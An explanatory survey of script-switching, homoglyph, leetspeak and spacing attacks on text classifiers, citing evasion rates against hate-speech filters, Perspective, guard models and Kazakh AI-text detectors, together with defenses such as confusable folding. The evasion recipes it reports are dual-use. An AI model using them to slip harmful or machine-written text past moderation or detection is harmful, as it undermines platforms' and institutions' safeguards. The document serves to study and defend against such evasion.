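# Script-switching as a zero-effort attack on text classifiers

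## What script-switching is and what makes it an attack

Script-switching means writing a whole message in a script other than the one a text classifier handles best. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari (the usual script of printed Hindi), and many languages have more than one. A text classifier is a program that labels messages, for example as "spam", "hate speech" or "written by AI". Social networks, universities and chatbot companies use classifiers to filter what people write. If a classifier catches a sentence in one script but misses it in another, a person can get past the filter by typing in the other script, which many people already do, without any tools or knowledge of how the filter works.

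### Script, language and transliteration

Some languages are written in more than one script. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Hindi, written in Devanagari and Latin letters, Serbian, in Cyrillic and Latin, and Urdu, in Perso-Arabic and increasingly in Latin. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) reports that when Google's keyboard team had to decide which script to support for Santali, one of India's officially listed languages, they found at least four in use. One script can also serve many languages. Devanagari is used for Hindi, Marathi, Konkani, Maithili and Sanskrit, according to *Aksharantar* (2022), which presents a transliteration dataset for Indian languages.

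Transliteration rewrites a text in another script but keeps the language and the words, whereas translation changes the language. Romanization is transliteration into the Latin script, by formal rules or by informal habit. For example, the Hindi for "How are you?" is आप कैसे हैं, and many Hindi speakers type it as "aap kaise hain", which someone who reads only English would not understand. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap* that the vocabulary, grammar and level of politeness of such a sentence all remain Hindi, and that it is not English in any sense.

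Code-mixing, the use of words from two or more languages in one message, is another separate phenomenon, though it often occurs with romanization. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a message to an Indian maternal health service: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message is in Hindi written in Latin letters, with the English word "month" and spelling that drops vowels. If a classifier gets it wrong, the cause could be the script, the mixing or the shortened spelling, and an experimenter cannot determine which from this message alone.

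### Why people type in a second script

People type South Asian languages in Latin script partly because of keyboards. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), the paper behind the widely used Dakshina dataset, reports that native-script keyboards are less common than Latin ones in South Asia. *Aksharantar* also attributes romanized typing to poor native keyboards and users' unfamiliarity with them.

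But keyboard difficulty can't fully explain why people romanize. Urdu and Sindhi are relatively easy to type on a native keyboard, yet the Dakshina paper finds that their speakers widely romanize them. Google's team saw many Indian users express a strong preference for typing in Latin letters even when they had a fully working Devanagari keyboard.

Sometimes a government introduces the second script. Kazakhs write their language in Cyrillic today, but Kazakhstan is officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet (Ozaman, 2026, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*). Kazakh also has an older Arabic-script tradition with well-established standards, and *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language-identification software, includes it. The same Kazakh sentence therefore has three legitimate written forms.

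How common is all this? The best direct figures come from Khullar and colleagues, who had access to about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations with the maternal health service. They report that romanized messages made up 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu. Their smaller test sample shows how much the habit varies by language:

| Language | Messages in the sample | Romanized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
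| Hindi | 860 | 702 | 82% |
| Telugu | 523 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 463 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 212 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 165 | 39% |

The shares come from people writing to one organization on WhatsApp, mostly mothers, pregnant women and caregivers, so the shares may not hold for news comments or school essays. Sharma and colleagues say that "hundreds of millions" of Indians communicate in romanized text, but they give no count of their own, and the percentages they cite come from the same WhatsApp data. Still, even the lowest share in the table is more than a third.

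Informal romanization has no standard spelling. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of the Urdu word for "what", which can appear as "kia", "kya" or "keeya". Writers follow the sound, so even a single Devanagari character can be romanized differently depending on its neighbors. The same opening syllable becomes "sam" in "sampurn" and "san" in "sanskrit". A classifier for romanized Hindi therefore has to handle many spellings of each word. An official alphabet, such as the new Kazakh one, removes much of that variation because it fixes which letter replaces which.

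### What the machine receives

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers write as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. Here is the Hindi greeting in three forms, with a slash between words (each space is itself a character, U+0020):

| Form | Text | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | आप कैसे हैं | U+0906 U+092A / U+0915 U+0948 U+0938 U+0947 / U+0939 U+0948 U+0902 |
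| Romanized | aap kaise hain | U+0061 U+0061 U+0070 / U+006B U+0061 U+0069 U+0073 U+0065 / U+0068 U+0061 U+0069 U+006E |
| Romanized, with one homoglyph | аap kaise hain | **U+0430** U+0061 U+0070 / U+006B U+0061 U+0069 U+0073 U+0065 / U+0068 U+0061 U+0069 U+006E |

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point. The first letter in the last row is a Cyrillic "а", which in most fonts is indistinguishable from a Latin "a". That row differs from the plain romanized one in only one of its fourteen characters, while the Devanagari and romanized rows share only the spaces. A person who reads both scripts reads all three rows as the same greeting.

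In most current language models, a tokenizer then turns the characters into a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on those. The script changes that sequence a great deal. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares token counts on Dakshina's sentences, which native speakers romanized by hand. With cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer, the romanized version needed only 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the native script. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, it needed 1.55 to 1.86 times as many in the nine languages of India that use Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues note that some newer tokenizers, such as the one for Llama 3, break Devanagari into individual bytes. Token counts don't predict accuracy, and a shorter sequence may be no easier to classify. But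 they do show that the model receives very different inputs for the two versions and has to learn from training data that they mean the same thing.

### Thresholds, error rates and evasion

A typical classifier computes a score s(x) for a text x and flags the text if s(x) is at least a threshold t. Its true positive rate is the share of target texts (the hateful, unsafe or machine-written ones) that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that it flags. For a guard model, which labels a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, researchers often report the unsafe-as-safe rate instead, which is the share of unsafe texts that the model labels safe.

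Raising the threshold reduces both the share of human text wrongly flagged and the share of machine text caught, so whoever sets it has to trade one kind of error for the other. In Ozaman's work on AI-text detectors for Kazakh, one detector at its default threshold flagged 24.4% of 50-word excerpts by human writers as machine-written. Ozaman then chose a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of a separate set of human passages. The share of wrongly flagged excerpts fell to 1.0%, but the detector caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM, a language model built in Kazakhstan.

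A threshold chosen this way holds for text like the text used to choose it. If a change of script lowers all the scores, target texts can fall below the threshold even when the classifier still ranks them above innocent ones. If the change raises the scores, innocent writers get flagged.

Evasion is the deliberate use of such misses. In its catalog of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes evasion as altering inputs so that a trained model labels them wrongly, without changing the model itself. A spammer gains nothing from an advertisement that no longer makes sense, and NIST adds that altered text has to keep the meaning of the original.

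### Two definitions

Let f be a classifier and x a message that f correctly flags.

In a crafted attack, the attacker searches for an altered text x′ such that f(x′) is benign while readers still take x′ to mean x. Research on images has a standard mathematical version, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write as follows:

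δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the model is, and ε caps the size of the change. The attacker searches all changes within that cap for the one that increases L most. Text does not allow arbitrarily small changes, so attackers apply the same logic to swaps of letters or words. The most damaging change depends on the classifier f, so it may differ for another classifier.

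In a script switch, the writer converts a text x using a rule T, such as "write Hindi in Latin letters". The writer chooses T without reference to the classifier f, so no optimization is involved. The switch succeeds if f labels T(x) benign while people who read both scripts agree that T(x) means the same as x.

When measuring this, it is easy to forget the starting condition that f flags x. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of romanized insults. If it also misses 40% of the same insults in Devanagari, switching scripts may have had no effect. An evaluation should measure the share of messages flagged in the original script that pass after conversion. This requires a paired test, which gives the classifier the same messages in both scripts.

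The two definitions are less distinct than the notation suggests. Many crafted changes involve no search either. Ozaman's homoglyph test replaces 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes, and *CHALIS* makes its substitutions at random. Neither procedure consults a classifier. They count as crafted because of their purpose, since a stray Cyrillic letter in a Latin word doesn't help the reader, whereas romanized Hindi has an obvious use apart from evading filters. Even this distinction has exceptions, as Ozaman finds that ordinary Kazakh text often contains Latin look-alikes that nobody put there to deceive. Script-switching can also involve search. A person who posts in Devanagari, gets blocked, and tries again in Latin letters has searched over two options, so "without reference to f" describes only the pure case.

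The pure case favors the defender in one way. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Romanized text fits this description, although loose spelling makes the distribution wide. A search against f produces new inputs whenever f changes, so its distribution isn't fixed.

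### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers write down their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attack requires. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defenses against tiny image changes rarely specified a threat model, and proposed a set of questions to correct this.

An attacker's goal may be to get one specific wrong label or any wrong label. The distinction doesn't matter for a filter with only two labels, since the only wrong label for a harmful message is "benign".

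An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from full access to its internals ("white-box") to none ("black-box"). A black-box attacker can usually still send the model test inputs and see its answers, and NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Script-switching needs no queries, and of the six attacker capabilities in NIST's catalog, which include control of the training data and control of the source code, it uses only control over the input. The attacker in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of crafted attacks on hate-speech detectors, also controls the input completely and has no view of the model's internals, though one of the study's six attacks requires some knowledge of the training data.

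Then comes the action space, meaning the set of inputs that the attacker is free to submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five, from the tightest to the loosest:

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Does a script switch fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given item, with changes that no human can detect | They found no convincing one | No, every letter changes |
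| Content-preserving perturbation | A given item, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter | Yes, when one particular message must get through |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a human would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | Yes, where the audience already types that way |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers some payload | Email spam | Yes, when the writer composes in the second script from the start |
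| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone | Only trivially, since the message still has to mean something |

The homoglyph sentence above belongs in or very near the top row, and such invisible changes have got past AI-text detectors. Script-switching belongs in the middle of the table, but exactly where depends on the writer and the audience. A person who copies a fixed text into Latin letters is altering a given item, whereas a person who thinks in Hindi and types in Latin letters has no original to alter, and only the experimenter supplies an x. Readers who romanize every day find such text normal, while the viewers in the boxing example tolerate odd cropping because they want to see the match.

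Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, which is the closest in their paper to script-switching. The attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. Every classifier with a nonzero error rate is open to this. Switching scripts improves the odds by picking ordinary inputs from a region where errors may be more frequent.

### Where "zero-effort" comes from

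The phrase "zero-effort" has a precise meaning in the testing of biometric devices such as fingerprint readers. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) define an impostor attempt as zero-effort if the person submits their own biometric feature as though trying to match their own stored record, but the device compares it with somebody else's. With a signature reader, for example, the impostor signs their own name. Their guidelines don't cover "active" impostor attempts, in which the person imitates the target. AKIT, an Estonian glossary of security terms, attributes very similar wording to two international standards in its entry *zero-effort impostor attempt*. Security researchers later applied the phrase more broadly, to a set of assumptions. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), for example, refers to early work on face and fingerprint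 recognition under a "zero-effort threat model".

The parallel with script-switching is fairly good, because in both cases a person does what they would do anyway and the system errs without any effort to cause it. However, "zero-effort attack" is only a description here and isn't an established name for script-switching.

In biometrics, a zero-effort attempt was a way to measure how often a device confuses two people, and was never much of an attack. The field has since grown uneasy with the word "impostor". The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry group that certifies login devices, now uses "non-mated comparison trial" and includes a note that the old "impostor trials" do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors are present. The relevant international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and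 reporting* (2021), does not list "zero-effort" among its terms and places people who deliberately try to subvert the system outside its scope. By the same reasoning, an experimenter who romanizes a benchmark and counts the misses has measured an error rate, not how people who want to evade a filter behave.

### An attack or a gap in coverage?

Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of miss. Some treat switching scripts as an attack. Others see a gap in language coverage, where a system built and tested mainly on one script fails people who write in another.

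The case for calling script-switching an attack rests on who sends the message. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition under which an input is adversarial if an adversary supplied it to cause a mistake, even if the input itself is ordinary. A romanized threat from someone dodging a filter meets that definition. NIST's catalog counts a similar trick as evasion, in which a user draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters. It argues that the chatbot should have treated the drawing and the plain word alike because they mean the same thing. The same argument applies to a message that could be written in either of two scripts.

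The case for calling script-switching a "gap" rather than an attack is that most of the messages come from people who aren't trying to evade a classifier. Khullar and colleagues study no adversary and describe a "safety blind spot" that hurts patients. *CHALIS* lists transliteration and homoglyphs as separate difficulties and uses the word "attack" only for homoglyphs. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) sorts the earlier work it reviews into studies of natural romanized text and studies of romanization as a useful tool, neither of which requires an attacker. Even research on abusive posts can take this view. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) attributes the difficulty of romanized text to inconsistent spelling (the Hindi word "humara" also appears as "humaraa" and "hamara") and describes writing this way as widespread. Ozaman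 is neutral and classes both the Latin-alphabet and the homoglyph versions as "stress tests".

NIST's catalog excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, so whether a sentence the classifier misses belongs in the catalog depends on the sender's intent. The classifier has no access to that intent, and benchmark scores don't record it. Evidence of an attack would have to come from behavior, such as users changing scripts after a filter blocks them.

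The developer first has to test and train the classifier on both scripts, whether or not script-switching is called an attack. The distinction matters more afterwards, because people who romanize out of habit will go on typing as before, and a classifier that has learned their spelling will keep working, while an evader who finds that Latin letters no longer get through has a reason to try something else.

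## Crafted character attacks: homoglyphs, misspellings and leetspeak

An evader whose Latin-letter messages are blocked can still change single letters, as people did long before neural classifiers existed. In the earliest case that Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found (*Bad Characters*, 2021), scammers collected PayPal passwords in July 2000 through a web address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l".

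Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols (as in "n00b" for "noob"), also seems to have begun as evasion. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, give two accounts of its origin: either hackers used it to keep their pages out of keyword searches, or users of early bulletin boards used it to avoid censorship. Gamers then adopted it as slang. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people spreading misleading posts in Spanish used it for evasion again, writing "vacuna" (vaccine) as "v4cun4", along with other disguises such as "nacuva" and "V.A.C.U.N.A".

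### How one changed letter hides a word

Many text classifiers use a subword tokenizer. An algorithm such as byte pair encoding or WordPiece builds the tokenizer's vocabulary by keeping frequent character sequences from a large body of text as single pieces. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare word is split into several.

Imagine a classifier that looks for messages about gardening. Its toy vocabulary has the pieces "garden", "den" and "ren", some other common words, and every single character, including the Cyrillic "а". The tokenizer works from left to right and always takes the longest piece that fits:

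| Change | Text | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | garden | garden |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic "а") | gаrden | g + а + r + den |
| Misspelling | gadren | g + a + d + ren |
| Leetspeak | g4rden | g + 4 + r + den |
| Added space | gar den | g + a + r + den |

Suppose the classifier gives each piece a weight, adds the weights, and flags any message that scores 1.5 or more. In training it learned a weight of 2 for "garden" and 0.5 for "rain". It learned roughly 0 for single letters and for "den", because those appear in messages on every topic. "My garden needs rain" scores 2.5, so the classifier flags it. With any of the four altered spellings, the message scores 0.5 and passes. Real classifiers also use the order and context of the pieces, so they may still flag a long message because of the rest of its text.

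If the vocabulary has no piece for the odd character, the tokenizer substitutes a catch-all "unknown" token. Boucher and colleagues describe homoglyphs becoming either this token or a rare piece about which the model has learned little. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, used a search to decide which characters to change. The search often selected characters in names and main verbs, the words that mattered most for matching a claim to its evidence.

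However, a classifier can learn to associate the unknown token with a particular class. *All You Need is "Love"*, the 2018 study of hate-speech detectors by Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, describes a model that seemed unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones. On average, more than 40% of the words in an offensive tweet were unknown to the model, and it associated the unknown token with harmless text. Garbling a message would help an evader against that model, but would get the message flagged by a model that had learned the opposite association.

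*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that swapping characters for visually similar ones had little or no effect on human readers but substantially reduced the accuracy of the language models it tested. An attacker can make such swaps without knowing the language.

### Hate-speech detectors and the fate of an early attack

Gröndahl and colleagues tested six text changes on seven classifiers to see what happens when writers try to avoid detection. Earlier researchers had assumed that writers did not try. To create misspellings, they swapped two letters inside a word but left the first and last in place, because readers rely on those most.

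The table shows results for two of the classifiers, one that works on short character sequences and one that works on whole words. The scores are F1 for the hateful class, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are hateful (1 is perfect). "Retrained" means the researchers added altered examples to the training data.

| Change to the text | Character model | Character model, retrained | Word model | Word model, retrained |
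|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Misspellings | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Leetspeak | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words typical of harmless posts appended | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The two models were trained on different datasets, so their drops in score are more comparable than the scores themselves. The character model loses less from misspellings and leetspeak because changing a letter leaves many of its short character sequences intact. Retraining raised the word model's score by 0.52 against leetspeak and 0.26 against misspellings. Gröndahl and colleagues had expected leetspeak to show the larger gain, because their version always replaces a given letter with the same digit, whereas a long word can be misspelled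 in many ways. Retraining barely helped the word model when spaces were removed, since the whole message becomes one unknown word.

Their strongest attack removed the spaces and added the word "love". It cut the scores of all five word models to 0.01 or less and those of the two character models to 0.52 and 0.55.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's widely used service for scoring how toxic a comment is. In 2017 Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had fooled it with misspellings and stray punctuation, which lowered the scores of nine rude sentences to between 0.02 and 0.20. The same altered sentences scored between 0.38 and 0.94 when Gröndahl's team resubmitted them a year later, so Google had evidently updated the model. The "love" attack still brought all nine below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

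Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, likewise found that the 2017 attack had become "futile". The paper's newest references date from 2019, so the test is probably about that old. Perspective was still vulnerable to their own best attack, which combined underscores with look-alike letters and moved 79.8% of the tweets in their dataset out of the "toxic" range. The figure rises to 86.8% if it includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score, only a message that it needed more training data for "this language". The attack also succeeds on unscored comments if the platform publishes them.

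Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat these tests after that date. The service's weaknesses also affected research, not only comment moderation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reviewed 223 research papers that used the service. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison, and the other 140 used it to measure toxicity online, filter training data or evaluate language models.

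### AI-text detectors and invisible changes

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, tried homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text. The detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and it caught 97.44% of 5,000 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They then replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text with look-alikes, choosing the positions at random:

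| Letters replaced | Share of machine texts still caught |
|---|---|
| None | 97.44% |
| p | 42.25% |
| c | 36.94% |
| a | 20.40% |
| e | 16.11% |
| a and e | 13.57% |

Replacing every "a" and "e" reduced the share of text the detector caught to 0.26%, while misspelling 5% of the words, using a list of common human errors, reduced it to 22.68%.

The detector classified machine text with a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters as human, although no human writes like that. To explain this, Wolff and Wolff measured how predictable each word was by its rank in a small GPT-2 model's list of predictions. The average rank was 14 in machine text, 128 in human text and 371 in machine text with homoglyphs, which put the altered text even further from typical machine text than human writing is. They conclude that the detector had learned to recognize machine text and treated everything else as human.

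Boucher and colleagues made changes that are harder to see and used a search algorithm to place them. Besides homoglyphs, they used invisible characters, control codes that reverse the display order of letters, and backspace codes that hide an inserted letter. The algorithm, differential evolution, starts with 32 random versions of a sentence, submits them to the classifier, combines the more successful ones, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. This takes at most about 350 queries per sentence. Up to five changes per sentence reduced the performance of an IBM toxicity classifier by as much as 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokenizer discards them.

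### Results from 2026

Six years after Wolff and Wolff, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, repeated the homoglyph test on another RoBERTa detector. It had learned from M4, a newer collection of human and machine texts. Their October 2026 paper gives results by the share of characters replaced:

| Characters replaced | Average number of swaps per text | Texts that evade detection | Mean detector score |
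|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Replacing 5% of the characters had far less effect here than replacing 1.5% had in the 2020 study. The detector, its training data and the generators all differ between the two studies, so this isn't evidence that detectors in general have improved. Evasion stops rising at about 41%. The mean score at each rate is close to the share of texts still detected, which suggests that nearly every text scored close to either 0 or 1. If so, each text's score either flipped from one extreme to the other or hardly changed, and extra swaps had no effect on the texts that hadn't flipped by the time evasion stopped rising.

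Rewording was a much weaker attack on the same detector. After a language model rewrote machine-generated texts three times to make them sound more human, the detector missed only 5% of them.

The detector's threshold seriously qualifies the 41% figure. At its default setting, the detector wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts, which makes it too error-prone to use on formal writing. With a threshold strict enough to clear all of those abstracts, it caught only 1.2% of machine texts, so an evader would hardly need an attack. Homoglyphs succeeded 97% of the time at that threshold.

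*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, June 2026) changes how words look on the page and largely leaves their spelling alone. The researchers hid harmful expressions in harmless text, using spacing, emphasis and layout to make them stand out to human readers. They tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and open guard models, and allowed themselves three queries to the detector. The systems detected fewer than 1% of the resulting texts, while people recognized the hidden content more than 86% of the time. The three queries don't include the two-round user study that the researchers first ran to find layouts people could read. The attack also depends on the platform preserving the formatting.

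Character tricks also depend on whether a system accepts and transmits the characters. The online demo of GLTR, a tool that helps people spot machine text, did not accept Cyrillic letters, so Wolff and Wolff had to use an accented "é". But *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived transmission over SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android and iOS.

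### How much effort each attack takes

The most elaborate attacks use gradients. A gradient measures how much the classifier's error would change with each small change to the input, so an attacker can calculate which letter to replace instead of finding it by trial and error. HotFlip, a 2018 method that works this way, requires access to the model's internals, which the operator of a commercial filter doesn't publish.

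| Effort, from least to most | What the attacker needs | Example | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by habit | A keyboard | Romanized Hindi | 0 |
| Pasting from a converter | A website or free program | The leetspeak generator that Huertas-García and colleagues published | 0 |
| Random substitution | A short program and a choice of letters | Wolff and Wolff; Creanga and Dinu | 0 |
| Search with queries | Repeated access to the classifier | Yang and colleagues; Boucher and colleagues | 3; up to about 350 |
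| Gradients | The model's internals | HotFlip | None to the live filter, since the attacker has a copy |

Misspelling words or deleting spaces by hand is a borderline case. Anyone can do it without tools or queries, but it takes more effort than typing by habit, because the writer has to deliberately depart from normal spelling and readers have to decode the result. Leetspeak between gamers belongs in the first row, since for them it is a habit. Wolff and Wolff's lowest figure also depended partly on queries, because they tested several options on the detector to learn that "a" and "e" were the best letters to replace.

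Putting more effort into an attack doesn't reliably make it better at evading a classifier. In Kahu and Ahuja's test on Perspective, deleting all the spaces moved 79.8% of tweets out of the "toxic" range, while using look-alike letters in the three most toxic words, which they found by querying the service, moved 57.2%. Extra information about the classifier may not help much either. Boucher and colleagues tested an attack on a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other. The attack succeeded 80.0% of the time with access to the model's probabilities and 79.6% with only its final labels.

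### Folding look-alikes and flagging mixed words

A defender might first try NFKC, a standard Unicode clean-up that merges variant forms of the same character, such as wide and ordinary Latin letters. It does nothing against the homoglyphs here, because the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are separate letters. When Creanga and Dinu applied it to their altered texts, evasion stayed at 41%.

The usual remedy is confusable folding, which replaces each look-alike with one agreed character. The method comes from the Unicode Consortium's technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), which has an accompanying file of look-alikes. The file maps about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the programmer paultendo. A website can use it to detect that a new user called "аdmin", with a Cyrillic first letter, would be mistaken for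 "admin", by folding both names and checking whether the results match. paultendo notes that the file is meant for this kind of detection, not for rewriting text.

Classifier developers use the idea to rewrite text anyway, and it works well on English. Creanga and Dinu replaced common look-alikes with Latin letters before the tokenizer ran, and evasion fell from 41% to 2%. In the gardening example, folding turns "gаrden" back into "garden", so the word is again a single piece with a weight of 2.

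A second defense flags any word that contains letters from more than one script. UnicodeFYI's *Mixed-Script Detection* explains that most legitimate text uses a single script, so mixing scripts within one name or web address is a strong sign of deception. Web browsers use such checks to decide when to show an address in a coded form that exposes the foreign letters. The signal is weaker in running text because ordinary Kazakh writing often contains stray Latin look-alikes.

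A mixed-script flag can catch a look-alike that is missing from the folding table, and folding can catch a word made up entirely of look-alikes, which the flag would miss. For example, "ѕсоре" looks like the English "scope" but consists of five Cyrillic letters, so it doesn't mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium calls such cases whole-script confusables.

Invisible characters need separate treatment. A filter can usually delete them, but Persian spelling uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep certain letters from connecting. Boucher and colleagues also tried converting text to an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, which addresses all four of their attack types in one step. This stopped every attack in an English-to-French translation test except some homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the translation quality of unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software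 sometimes misread it.

### Why a message in one ordinary script gets through

Here is the Hindi greeting "How are you?" again, passed through a filter that folds look-alikes to Latin and flags mixed words:

| Text | After folding | Mixed words in the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| аap kaise hain (Cyrillic first letter) | aap kaise hain | 1 | Flagged and repaired |
| aap kaise hain | aap kaise hain | 0 | Passes unchanged |
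| आप कैसे हैं | आप कैसे हैं | 0 | Passes unchanged |

The romanized greeting contains only ordinary Latin letters, and the Devanagari one only ordinary Devanagari letters, so neither has anything to fold or flag. Folding matches characters by shape, and आप looks nothing like "aap". The two are related by sound, so converting one into the other requires a transliteration system, which has to handle informal spelling and makes its own errors. Even after a perfect clean-up, the classifier still needs training on both scripts.

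A cruder rule that flags every Hindi message in Latin letters would flag more than four-fifths of the Hindi messages on the WhatsApp service for mothers described earlier.

### What folding does to innocent text

Folding matches letters by shape, so it can also damage legitimate text. All four letters of the Russian word "роса" (dew, pronounced roughly "rosa") have Latin look-alikes, so folding to Latin produces "poca", which isn't a Russian word in any script. In "корова" (cow), a table that covers only the closest look-alikes changes both "о"s, the "р" and the "а" but leaves "к" and "в" in Cyrillic. A mixed-script check would flag the result if it ran after the folding. For a classifier trained on Russian, folding has the same effect as a homoglyph attack, because it breaks words into the same kinds of pieces and removes the same evidence. Creanga and Dinu tested only English, where folding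 toward Latin is the right direction, so their experiment could not have revealed this damage.

A more careful filter would decide word by word whether to convert look-alikes to Latin or Cyrillic. The letters "к" and "в" mark "корова" as Cyrillic, so any Latin look-alikes in it should become Cyrillic. "Роса" has no letter that marks it as Cyrillic, so the filter would have to go by the neighboring words. For Kazakh in its current Cyrillic spelling, look-alikes should become Cyrillic. As Kazakhstan moves to its Latin alphabet, the right choice will depend on which alphabet each writer is using.

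## Kazakh AI-text detectors tested with a new alphabet and with homoglyphs

Ozaman's October 2026 study tested a script switch and a homoglyph attack on the same AI-text detectors for Kazakh. The script switch reduced detection far more. One of the two strongest detectors caught about 99% of machine-written passages in ordinary Cyrillic. Swapping some letters for Latin look-alikes reduced that to 63.3%, and converting the passages to a Latin alphabet reduced it to zero.

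Universities in Kazakhstan already pay for AI-text detectors. The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Kazakh Universities* (2026) reports that one medical university signed a contract worth about $27,000, although the education ministry says detectors cannot provide indisputable proof of misconduct. Ozaman tested only detectors that anyone can download or train, not commercial products.

### An alphabet still in draft

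People in Kazakhstan have written Kazakh in Cyrillic since 1940. In 2017 the president ordered a switch to Latin letters by 2025, and the government has since gone through several designs. The first marked special Kazakh sounds with apostrophes, and a 2018 revision used acute accents instead. In January 2021 the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2021) presented an alphabet of 31 characters, including ä, ğ and ş, and planned to phase it in between 2023 and 2031. Ozaman used the 2021 alphabet. Here is "The weather is good today" in Cyrillic, in that alphabet, and in Cyrillic with a homoglyph:

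| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic | Бүгін ауа райы жақсы |
| 2021 Latin alphabet | Bügın aua raiy jaqsy |
| Cyrillic, with a Latin "i" in the first word | Бүгiн ауа райы жақсы |

Kazakhstan's switch to Latin script has stalled. Linguists can't agree on how to write the sounds of four Cyrillic letters (и, й, ы and і), according to Lada.kz's *Языковой тупик в Казахстане* ("Language deadlock in Kazakhstan"), though a government plan still calls for 15% of citizens to use Latin script by 2029. An official said at a September 2026 briefing that there was no deadline and that nobody had grounds to use any Latin version before the government approves one, according to BAQ.KZ's *Қазақ тілі латын графикасына қашан көшеді?* ("When will Kazakh move to the Latin script?").

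The institute that built KazLLM added Latin-script Kazakh to a newer model, Oylan 2.5, because users often requested it in their feedback, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Made in Kazakhstan* (2025). A student may therefore be able to get Latin-script text from a chatbot without a converter.

### The passages, the detectors and the 1% threshold

Ozaman's dataset, AINA-KK, contains 3,811 human passages from encyclopedia, news, educational and other web pages, all dating from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Another 5,597 passages come from nine AI systems. Some are entirely machine-written, and others are mixed, such as a human opening that a model continued or a human text that a model polished.

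Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages from the finished dataset and judged only 33 valid. Most of the rest were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation. The false positive rates therefore apply to Kazakh text as it appears on the web and could differ for clean student essays.

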